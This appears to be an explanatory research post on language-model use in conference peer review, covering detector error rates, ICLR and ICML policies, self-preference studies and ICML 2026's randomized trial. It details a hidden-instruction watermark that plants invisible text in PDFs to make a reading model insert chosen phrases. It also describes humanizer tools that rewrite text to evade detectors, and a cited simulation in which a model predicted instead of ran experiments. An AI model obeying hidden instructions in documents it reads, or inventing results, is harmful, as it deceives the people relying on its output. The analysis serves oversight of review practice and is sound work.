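The commercial detectors mistook about 3% of polished reviews for model-written ones. That is a problem at the scale of a conference, but Kim and colleagues write that detectors "frequently" made this mistake, which is too strong for the commercial ones. The rate also varied with the model that did the polishing. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a smaller Qwen model.

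Pangram labeled more polished reviews as model-written, around 20%, when the instructions didn't tell the model to preserve the content or when the reviewer attached the paper. In these cases, the model sometimes added points of its own. A reviewer who doesn't compare the polished review with the original may submit criticisms that the model added, while believing that the model only fixed the grammar.

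Saha and colleagues argue that Pangram's 21% probably overstates the share of fully model-written reviews at ICLR. Careful polishing could explain only a small part of the 21%. Even if people had written and then polished all 75,800 reviews, an error rate of 3.1% would produce about 2,350 flags, far fewer than the 15,899 Pangram reported. Expanded notes are a more serious problem, because Pangram classed nearly all of them as fully model-written although a person had supplied the main points. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews in which a model did most of the writing. Some unknown fraction of those reviewers had read the paper and reached their own view.

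The other headline figure, that over half of the reviews showed some model use, is probably too low, because Pangram labeled 74.7% of polished reviews as human-written in the same test. The ICML 2026 figures fit this pattern. Under the looser rule, Pangram classed 37.0% of reviews as human-written, but only 8.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had not used a model. Part of the gap may arise because reviewers can use a model to understand a paper without leaving any trace in the review.

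Reviewers can also try to hide their use of a model. Saha and colleagues ran some of the reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. The three free detectors then classified all of these reviews as human-written. Pangram still labeled 44.6% of the fully model-written reviews as model-written and another 48.2% as mixed. GPTZero flagged 86.7% of the fully model-written reviews, but it also flagged 65.6% of the humanized versions of polished human reviews, so a reviewer who used such a tool to avoid a false accusation would have made one far more likely.

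### Counting wrongful accusations

An error rate that hardly affects an estimate can still harm many people if a conference uses the detector to punish reviewers. Pangram did not class 59,901 of the 75,800 reviews as fully model-written. Suppose that people wrote all of these, with or without some help:

- With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly accuse the reviewers behind about 60 reviews.
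- With a rate of 1%, which is what GPTZero scored on unassisted reviews, it would wrongly accuse those behind about 599.

If only the reviews with no sign of model use count as human-written, there are at most 37,900 of them, and the number of wrongful accusations falls to about 38 at a 0.1% error rate and 379 at a 1% error rate. If reviewers had used models to polish another 20,000 reviews, a 3.1% error rate on those would add about 620 wrongful accusations.

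Sixty errors among nearly 16,000 flagged reviews would have a negligible effect on the estimated share, and even 599 would change it by less than one percentage point. The consequences for an accused reviewer could be serious, since ICLR's penalties include rejecting all of that person's submissions, which also punishes the coauthors. The Chicago researchers propose that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, for instance 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. At ICLR, a 0.5% rate applied to 59,901 reviews would produce about 300 false positives.

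Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags, though it is hard to say by how much. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews and their errors were unrelated, both would flag only about six of the 59,901. But Pangram and GPTZero are both less reliable on polished text, so their errors probably overlap. Errors may also cluster by reviewer, because ICLR reviewers wrote about four reviews each and a detector that misclassifies someone's natural style as a model's could flag all four.

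In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial model use. The organizers relied on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged, along with authors' declarations and other checks. Saha and colleagues consider using a detector this way more defensible than judging a single short review, because chance errors are unlikely to affect most of a paper's many passages. They add that this holds only if an author's style doesn't cause the same error throughout.

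ICML tried to avoid judging style altogether in 2026 by hiding instructions to language models in the papers it sent to reviewers.

### ICLR's rules and penalties

ICLR had published its rules before the reviews came in. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model, and they were responsible for whatever it produced. Reviewers could use one to improve grammar and clarity. A reviewer who generated a whole review would be responsible for any false statements in it, and could breach confidentiality by giving the model an unpublished paper. Either false statements or a breach of confidentiality could lead to the desk rejection of all the reviewer's own papers.

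Pangram's detector could not show whether a reviewer had disclosed using a model, whether the model kept the paper confidential, or whether the review was wrong, so its figure of 15,899 flagged reviews is not a count of violations.

The day after Pangram published its results, ICLR said it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews needed a closer look. It would act only when an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. It asked authors to report bad reviews confidentially, but as Plagiarism Today points out, they have little reason to report a model-written review that gives them a good score.

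ICLR said in a later retrospective that it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely model-written. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, as they would a very short review. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgments but used a model for the writing. It said it would exclude reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews from future reviewing.

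This arrangement protects people from a detector's mistakes, but enforcement then depends on area chairs, who had an unusually difficult year. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs to every paper.

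ICLR was stricter about fabricated references, which it could confirm. Area chairs and then program chairs checked the references that an automated tool had flagged. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, subject to appeal.

ICLR did not report how many people it penalized for misusing models. In its retrospective, it wrote that it had desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, but it gave no separate figure for fabricated references or undisclosed model use. It also gave no number for penalized reviewers, although in November it had promised a transparent update on both. The total number of desk rejections is also uncertain. In a later post on its 2027 policies, ICLR wrote that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee and that it had desk-rejected a quarter of those. That would be about 980 papers, so ICLR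 probably counted submissions differently in the two posts.

### The next edition

According to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 submissions, roughly three times as many as the year before. ICLR had tried to limit the load by capping submissions at 20 per author, or one if none of the paper's authors was qualified to review.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and program chairs may see this material, but the paper's authors don't. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now also requires every paper to include a section on AI use.

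The rule for reviewers addresses whether a person judged the paper before the model wrote about it, which EditLens cannot determine. An honest reviewer who had a model expand six objections into a page can now show the original objections. The policy forbids having a model write the rough notes too, but catching a reviewer who did so would again require a detector or an obvious mistake.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scan of the 2027 reviews comparable to Pangram's, so complaints about them remain anecdotal.

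## Do model-assisted reviews favor model-assisted papers?

The higher scores in model-written reviews at ICLR 2026 raise the worry of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text like its own more highly. If reviewers let this tendency affect their reviews, authors who use a model gain an unfair advantage whenever a reviewer uses one too. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for self-preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and from ICML in 2025.

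### Sorting the papers and reviews

Sharma and colleagues applied Liang and colleagues' method to one document at a time instead of a whole collection. The method estimates the share of model text (α) from word frequencies. The frequencies for human writing came from computer science abstracts, and those for model writing came from a model's paraphrases of the same abstracts. Documents with α above 0.15 counted as assisted, and the rest as human.

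These labels are rough. "Assisted" covers both heavily polished reviews and reviews written entirely by a model. The method has far less text to work with in a single review than in a whole conference, and reviews are written differently from abstracts. The model text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss some reviews written with Claude or Gemini. By this measure, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were assisted.

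### The apparent favoritism

The main analysis uses ICLR, which publishes reviews of rejected papers too. On its ten-point scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. The average ratings for 2024 and 2025 were:

| | Human review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but the gain was 0.38 points larger for assisted papers. Some subject areas might have both more model use and higher ratings, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts for subject:

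Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂T + β₃(X × T) + γZ + ε

Y is the rating. X equals 1 for an assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and T does the same for the review. Z stands for the subject area, γ for the areas' effects on ratings, and ε for the remaining variation. The product X × T, called the interaction term, equals 1 only when both the paper and the review are assisted. The estimates were:

- β₀ = 5.145, the expected rating when neither is assisted, in the subject area that serves as the baseline.
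- β₁ = −0.962, the difference for an assisted paper when the review is human.
- β₂ = 0.253, the difference an assisted review makes to a human paper.
- β₃ = 0.376, the extra difference when both are assisted.

An assisted review is therefore associated with a rating 0.253 points higher for a human paper and 0.253 + 0.376 = 0.629 points higher for an assisted one. The 95% confidence interval for the extra 0.376 points (β₃) is 0.22 to 0.53, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One of the subject areas combines alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and social questions, but the study gives no separate result for it.

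### Weak papers and lenient reviews

The regression adjusts for a paper's subject but not for its quality, which can create the appearance of favoritism. Suppose assisted reviews give weak papers an extra half point and strong papers nothing, whether or not a model helped write them. If 80% of assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, assisted reviews will add an average of 0.4 points to assisted papers and 0.2 to human ones. The regression would then show an interaction of 0.2 points, even though no reviewer had favored assisted papers.

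In the ICLR data, assisted reviews gave weak papers higher ratings than human reviews did, and assisted papers were more common among weak papers. Sharma and colleagues used one randomly chosen human review to measure each paper's quality, then compared the ratings in the remaining reviews. When the chosen review gave a 3 or lower, assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above human ones. The gap shrank to almost nothing for better papers. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of the group rated 3 or lower but only 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher.

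Some of this leniency could be an artifact of the detector. Models overuse words of praise, so the detector might flag a favorable review written by a person as assisted. But that should also raise the ratings that assisted reviews give strong papers, and the gap for those papers was close to zero.

A stricter test compares reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, 10,945 papers had at least one human and one assisted review. For each, Sharma and colleagues calculated

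Δ = average assisted rating − average human rating.

Δ is a paper's average score from model-assisted reviews minus its average score from human reviews. Both averages concern the same paper, so its topic and quality can't explain the difference between them. Δ averaged 0.340 for assisted papers and 0.244 for human papers. The gap between these two values was 0.096, down from 0.376, and the evidence that it was above zero was weak (p = 0.058).

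Even this remainder may come from the mix of papers. Of the papers in this comparison that could be sorted by quality, 52% of the assisted ones fell into the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human ones. Assisted reviews gave that group an extra 0.4 to 0.5 points and the others little extra, so the difference in mix alone would produce a gap of about 0.1. Within the four quality groups, the advantage that assisted reviews gave assisted papers over human ones ranged from −0.09 to +0.37, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

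Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favoritism to the large number of weak assisted papers. By this rough calculation, those papers account for only about a quarter of the 0.376. The rest disappears when assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper are compared, so it probably reflects other differences between papers that drew assisted reviews and papers that didn't. Some of the drop may also come from leaving out papers that had only one kind of review.

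### How firmly the study rules out favoritism

Model-assisted reviews may still favor model-assisted papers of middling quality. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, the interaction was about 0.5 and statistically significant for papers with a set-aside rating of 5 or 6, whose acceptance is most in doubt. The comparison within single papers showed no such effect, but it included only 66 and 65 assisted papers in those two groups, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

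A single human rating is also a poor measure of quality. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between two human reviewers' ratings of the same ICLR 2026 paper. Two papers in the same quality group may therefore differ widely in merit.

Among papers that ICLR accepted, the interaction fell to 0.134 and was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence against favoritism. Generous ratings help papers get accepted, so restricting the comparison to accepted papers can hide the effect of generosity. The NeurIPS and ICML data have the same problem, because about 95% of the papers available from those conferences were accepted. Sharma and colleagues describe the results there as null, but they report in their appendix a significant interaction of 0.183, on a six-point scale, for NeurIPS 2025. That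 estimate depends on just 107 model-assisted reviews of model-assisted papers and comes from one of several such tests, so it could be due to chance.

The study could use only final ratings, because the reviewing website overwrites the original ones. Reviewers often bring their ratings closer together during discussion, which would tend to hide differences between them, though most ratings don't change.

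The evidence for general leniency is stronger but still observational. Reviewers chose whether to use a model, and a rushed reviewer may be more likely to use one and less likely to find a paper's faults. Random assignment, which ICML tried in 2026, avoids this problem.

Russo and colleagues had found a smaller difference at ICLR 2024. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that assisted reviews rated papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper did. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that papers with an assisted review also had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher among borderline papers.

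### Reviews with no person involved

To see how a model reviews on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, using the conference's instructions and no request to be lenient or harsh. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Its ratings exceeded the human reviewers' average by 1.6 points for human-written papers and 2.2 points for model-assisted ones.

Near-constant model ratings produce that difference of 0.6 points even without favoritism. If a model gives every paper 6.5, a paper that people rate 4 gains 2.5 points and a paper they rate 6 gains half a point. Model-assisted papers had lower human ratings, so they gained more. In a sample of accepted papers, the difference disappeared.

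This squeezing of ratings into a narrow range, called rating compression, makes a review less useful even if an area chair corrects for overly generous ratings. Suppose three people would each give a weak paper 3 and a strong paper 8, a gap of five points between the averages. Replacing one of them with a model that always answers 6.5 reduces the gap to 3.3 points, and replacing two reduces it to 1.7.

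Ratings in real assisted reviews were much less compressed. They were about a quarter of a point higher for human papers than the ratings in human reviews, compared with 1.6 points higher for GPT-4o, and they still separated better papers from worse ones. Reviewers may have lowered the model's ratings, asked it to be critical, or used it only to write up their own objections. The data don't show which. But assisted reviews matched the final decision less often than human reviews did (73.8% versus 77.7%). Among papers with a set-aside rating of 5, over 90% of the mismatches were favorable ratings for papers that ICLR rejected.

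GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones differ widely in how generously they score papers. Baumann and colleagues had two models review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 150 ICLR 2027 submissions an average score of 3.95, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them 8.08. Written comments vary too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, but in 16 of 50 by a GPT model.

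Some newer models also distinguish good papers from bad better than GPT-4o did. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the model would rate the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baumann and colleagues found the same 71% for reviews that Pangram had flagged as fully model-written, and 82% for human reviews of the same papers. Part of that gap arises because most papers had more human reviews to average. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 75% for model-written reviews and 80% for human ones.

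### Self-preference in controlled tests

Experiments find a clearer preference for model-written papers than the conference data do. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, and had another model review both sets. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the model-written paper, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3%. To save time, the writing model had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the reviewing model gave high ratings to papers with invented evidence.

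Style probably explains part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average rating rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote papers in more confident or more cautious language while trying to keep the claims the same. All six models they tested favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the opposite for 2.8%.

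Declaring that a model had written a paper had the opposite effect. Leysen and colleagues changed only the section in which authors declare their use of AI. All six of their AI reviewers gave lower ratings when that section credited AI with all the work, while a declaration of help with writing made no significant difference. A reviewing model can therefore favor prose that resembles its own and still give a lower rating to a paper declared to be entirely the work of AI.

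These results are compatible with what Sharma and colleagues found. In the experiments, a model set the rating, and in Li's simulation a model had also written the whole paper. At the conferences, a person submitted each rating, and most of the assisted papers probably reported research done by people. Self-preference may become more visible if authors and reviewers hand over more of their work to models.

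### Meta-reviews

Area chairs seem to use models even more than reviewers do. Sharma and colleagues classified 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews as assisted. After controlling for the average rating, the spread of ratings and the subject area, they found that assisted meta-reviews were associated with about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a chance of roughly 55% compared with 50%.

Given the reviews of 230 papers and told to decide by itself, GPT-4o accepted 19.1%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. ICLR had accepted every paper that GPT-4o did. Area chairs were evidently not just copying the verdict of a model like GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use models to summarize the case for papers they have already decided to accept, but write rejections themselves. More lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use a model.

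### Leniency and safety claims

Leniency toward weak papers damages certification more than equal generosity toward all papers. A conference can offset equal generosity by raising its acceptance threshold, but extra points for weak papers change which papers get in. Suppose 300 of 1,000 safety papers have sound evidence, and reviewers accept 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Of the 250 accepted papers, 28% are unsound. If leniency raises the acceptance rate for unsound papers to 15%, their share of accepted papers rises to 37%.

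A regulator might let a company deploy a system because a peer-reviewed paper reports that a monitor catches most sabotage attempts. If the paper tested only crude attempts, a careful reviewer might have rejected it. A lenient review makes it more likely that the paper is published and that the regulator treats the monitor as proven. One assisted review has a small effect on average, since raising one of four ratings by half a point raises their average by an eighth of a point. The effect matters mostly for borderline papers, or when several reviewers of the same paper use a model. A paper can get a low rating even if its claims are true, so the data can't show how many false claims pass review.

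Models may also be too hard on papers that report problems. Li and colleagues found that human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts used more negative words, and that the low-scoring papers often dealt with risks, bias, adversarial attacks or limitations. This is a correlation in a small sample, and the study was not specifically about safety research. Together with the preference for confident wording, the finding suggests that a model could give a paper claiming that a safeguard works an easier review than an equally good paper showing how it fails.

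## Two rules, hidden watermarks and a randomized trial: ICML 2026

A study of finished reviews can't fully separate the effect of a language model from the habits of the people who choose to use one. ICML could separate them better in 2026 because it ran its reviewing under two rules on model use and assigned some papers and reviewers to a rule at random. It enforced the stricter rule with a hidden-instruction watermark, which is text in a paper's PDF that is invisible to human readers and instructs a model to include chosen phrases in its output.

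### The two rules

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it kept the ban as its "conservative" policy, with an exception for tools such as web search and spelling checkers, which may contain a model the reviewer didn't intend to use. Under a second, "permissive" policy, reviewers could use a model to understand the paper, explore related work and polish a review they had written. They could give the model the unpublished paper if the service did not train on their data and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask the model to summarize the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

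In ICML's example of good practice under the permissive rule, the reviewer judges the paper without the model's help. The reviewer asks the model about unfamiliar mathematics while reading, then stops using it and writes the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and the verdict. The reviewer uses the model again only to polish the result. A finished review doesn't show whether the reviewer worked in that order.

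Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explained why the conference wanted two rules. They had surveyed past reviewers twice, receiving 150 replies to 1,100 invitations and then 74 replies to 500. In the second survey, when answering as reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% the permissive rule. Around 70% said they were likely to use a model for polishing, and around 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

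The organizers allowed polishing although they knew it would make enforcement harder. Even when a detector recognizes a model's wording, the permissive rule may allow that wording. Saha and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their tests of detectors, and argue that no conference can currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. A ban is also hard to enforce, because detectors classify most polished reviews as human-written and so miss the violations.

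### Matching papers with reviewers

Authors said whether they required the ban for their paper or would accept either rule. Reviewers said which rule they preferred, if any. Reviewers whose own papers required the ban had to be willing to review under it. Each reviewer then followed one rule for every paper they reviewed. Papers that required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while other papers could get a mix of reviewers from both rules.

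Authors required the ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers, according to Kim and colleagues. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom the organizers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% accepted either. The survey was a poor guide to these choices. It had suggested much more demand for a ban, but only 74 people replied, about half of whom said they would require it as authors.

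Most reviewers (63.0%) still ended up under the ban because the organizers assigned most of the flexible reviewers to it. They did not assign anyone who had asked for the permissive rule to the ban.

ICML does not publish which rule applied to each paper, so readers of an accepted safety paper can't find out whether its reviewers were allowed to use a language model.

### How other venues handle it

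*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* includes a survey of the rules at 111 venues in May 2026: 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 medical journals.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Model use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some use allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that allow some use of LLMs mostly permit help with language. Journals that allow some use focus more on confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

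The survey gives each venue one label, which doesn't fit ICML's two rules. It lists the conference under "some use allowed" and notes that the policy states only what it bans. But the permissive rule also lists allowed uses, and most of ICML's reviewers were working under a complete ban. Other labels are open to dispute too. The survey lists the computer vision conference ECCV as allowing polishing, while Kim and colleagues, in their own smaller comparison of policies, list ECCV 2026 among the venues that prohibit models altogether. The totals give a fair idea of how divided the field is, but a reviewer would still have to read each conference's rules.

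### How the watermark works

ICML adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added hidden text to the PDF instructing a model to include both phrases in its review. Software then searched each review for that paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

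Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method may catch only careless use, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes its answer into the review.

The method is much better at avoiding false accusations. The number of different pairs in a list of 170,000 phrases is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion,

so the chance that the organizers drew any given pair for a paper is about 1 in 14.4 billion. Agarwal and colleagues say only that it is smaller than one in ten billion.

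They also state that the risk of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban was 1 in 10,000. If each review contained exactly one pair of phrases from the list by coincidence, the risk of any false match would be about 53,000 divided by 14.4 billion, or 1 in 270,000. The stated risk is about 27 times higher.

Agarwal and colleagues give their figure without the calculation, but the proof in Rao and colleagues' paper suggests a reason for the difference. A review containing *m* phrases from the list contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, any of which could be the pair the organizers drew. The risk of a false match in at least one review is at most the total number of such pairs in all the reviews, divided by 14.4 billion. Rao and colleagues prove this for single phrases, and the same argument works for pairs. A risk of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to about 1.4 million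 pairs in total, or 27 per review, which is close to the 28 pairs in a review with eight phrases from the list. So the stated risk makes sense if a typical review used about eight of the 170,000 phrases by chance, which is believable if many of them are ordinary technical terms.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how people write, because the only randomness in the proof is the organizers' own draw. It holds even for a reviewer who has picked up words that language models often use. A text detector offers no such guarantee and may repeatedly misclassify the same person's writing. Rao and colleagues' test produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews.

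The 1-in-10,000 figure covers only coincidental matches. A genuine match is strong evidence that a model read the PDF and produced some of the review's text, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer also read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### The penalties

In March 2026 the organizers announced that they had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were working under the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which these 398 were the designated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so no papers were rejected because of them. An early version of the announcement mistakenly tied the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and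 the organizers corrected it on 26 March.

ICML also deleted the flagged reviews. For 51 reviewers with matches in more than half of their reviews, it deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the pool. The remaining 455 had matches in half or fewer. Perhaps these reviewers used a model only when short of time, or were careless only some of the time.

The search also matched about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive rule, and the organizers took no action on those. A reviewer could follow that rule and still produce a match, for example by having a model polish a review in a conversation where it had already read the paper. Many of these reviewers had asked for the permissive rule and were probably already more inclined to use models, so the higher rate doesn't show how well the ban worked.

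Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers desk-rejected. Reviewers also had to confirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned rule.

But the penalty fell on coauthors too, whatever they had done. It had nothing to do with the papers' merits, so anyone who treats acceptance as a sign of quality can't infer anything about the research from these 2026 rejections. If the 497 papers were as good as the average submission, about 130 of them would have been accepted. The organizers acknowledged that the penalty also disrupted other papers, since area chairs had to replace deleted reviews and some penalized reviewers might stop responding.

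In the essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls the whole exercise a farce. He argues that the conference based its rules on poorly designed surveys, and that each new procedure makes reviewing more burdensome and mechanical, which gives people more reason to hand it to a model. His complaint about the surveys is fair, since their results were far from the choices authors later made. It matters less for the penalties, because everyone ICML penalized had either chosen the ban or said they would accept it. His point about workload is harder to dismiss, because many of the reviewers who admitted to doubtful use said it was true of them.

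### The randomized trial

Kim and colleagues ran the trial between January and April 2026, randomizing papers and reviewers separately. All four of ICML's program chairs are among the study's authors, so the organizers were partly evaluating their own policy.

They started with the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule. They switched a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the ban, so only reviewers under the ban could review them. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive rule and could have reviewers under either rule.

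The trial included reviewers who had accepted either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. It randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. To keep the papers' quality from affecting the result, the analysis compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using only the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers left under the permissive rule | Same paper, permissive reviewers minus banned reviewers |
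|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The rule made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions, but reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive rule.

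Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 points, for papers under the permissive rule. Review length may explain part of the difference, which fell to 0.04 after Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. They cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful. The difference disappeared in the comparison within papers.

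In the survey after the trial, 76.2% of reviewers who used models said a model had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said it had saved them time. The area chairs' ratings give little support to the claim that the reviews improved, although they measure the effect of a rule rather than of using a model.

Nobody measured whether reviewers under either rule were better at finding errors, which is the outcome that matters most for a safety claim. Two reviewers can give a paper the same score even if only one noticed that its test for deception doesn't work. Kim and colleagues also report no separate results for safety papers.

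### How many reviewers broke the rules

The trial compares two rules, so its result depends on how many people followed them. Kim and colleagues offer three measures of rule-breaking under the ban, and they are far apart:

- The watermark flagged 1.5% of reviews.
- In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers said they had used a model.
- Pangram's detector classed about half of a sample of reviews as something other than human-written.

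The watermark counts only reviews in which both phrases survived, so 1.5% is a minimum.

The survey counts people instead of reviews, so someone who asked a model a single question about one paper counts as much as someone who had it write five reviews. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged honesty, but only about one reviewer in fourteen took part, and the organizers excluded those they had already caught. Correcting for the large share of award winners among the respondents raised the figure only to 23.3%. Another 124 reviewers weren't sure which rule they had been under, so some people may have broken the ban without realizing it.

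Pangram classed 52.2% of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, with a margin of error of about six points. Among reviewers who had asked for the ban, the share was only 59.0%. The rest includes "mixed" reviews, in which a model may only have polished some sentences. Such polishing still broke the rule, unless the reviewer had used one of the exempt spelling or grammar checkers. Saha and colleagues found that edits like those made by the writing aid Grammarly rarely caused the detectors to label a human review as AI-written, though they might still cause some "mixed" labels.

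The survey and detector results can't both be accurate for the same population. If 22.5% of reviewers had used a model for all their reviews, they would still account for less than half of the reviews that Pangram didn't class as human-written. Reviewers who broke the rules may have avoided the survey or lied in it. Pangram almost never flagged reviews from before ChatGPT, but it may overcount now because people who read a lot of model text may start to write like it.

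The watermark evidently missed most violations, though the share it caught depends on whether we count reviews or reviewers. If Pangram's results are accurate, it caught about one offending review in thirty. The 506 flagged reviewers were about 4.5% of those under the ban, and if 22.5% of the unflagged reviewers also used a model, ICML caught roughly one offending reviewer in six. Each reviewer wrote about five reviews, so careless ones had several chances to be caught.

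By their own account, reviewers broke the permissive rule even more often. Of the 425 respondents who worked under it, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, including 24.2% who had a model brainstorm feedback or questions and 16.2% who had it draft an outline or part of the review. Another 22.8% had a model expand their notes into full text, which the rule didn't clearly allow or forbid. The watermark doesn't help enforce this rule because it can't distinguish allowed uses from forbidden ones.

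The ban had some effect. Among reviewers who explained why they hadn't used a model, 61.7% mentioned the rules. The random assignment gives better evidence. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive rule, a gap of 12.8 percentage points.

### From the effect of a rule to the effect of a model

The ban changed only some reviewers' behavior, so a near-zero effect of the rule doesn't mean that models have no effect on scores. If the permissive rule led to model use in only about 13 extra reviews out of 100, the average difference in scores between the two rules would be about an eighth of the models' effect on those reviews.

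The dilution can be reversed by dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use. This is the writer's own calculation and not a result that Kim and colleagues report. Within papers, reviewers under the permissive rule scored 0.002 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.128 gives

0.002 / 0.128 ≈ 0.02,

with an interval from −0.067 / 0.128 ≈ −0.52 to 0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55. The best estimate is still close to zero, but the data don't exclude the possibility that using a model raises or lowers a reviewer's score by about half a point on the six-point scale. The interval easily includes the modest leniency that Sharma and colleagues found in assisted reviews at ICLR.

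The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The rule affects scores only by changing whether reviewers use a model. This would fail if, say, the ban made people read more carefully whether or not they obeyed it.
- The gap that Pangram measured is the real gap in use.
- Nobody used a model because of being told not to.
- Reviewers of the same paper don't influence each other's scores. In practice they read each other's reviews and discuss them, which could hide a difference.

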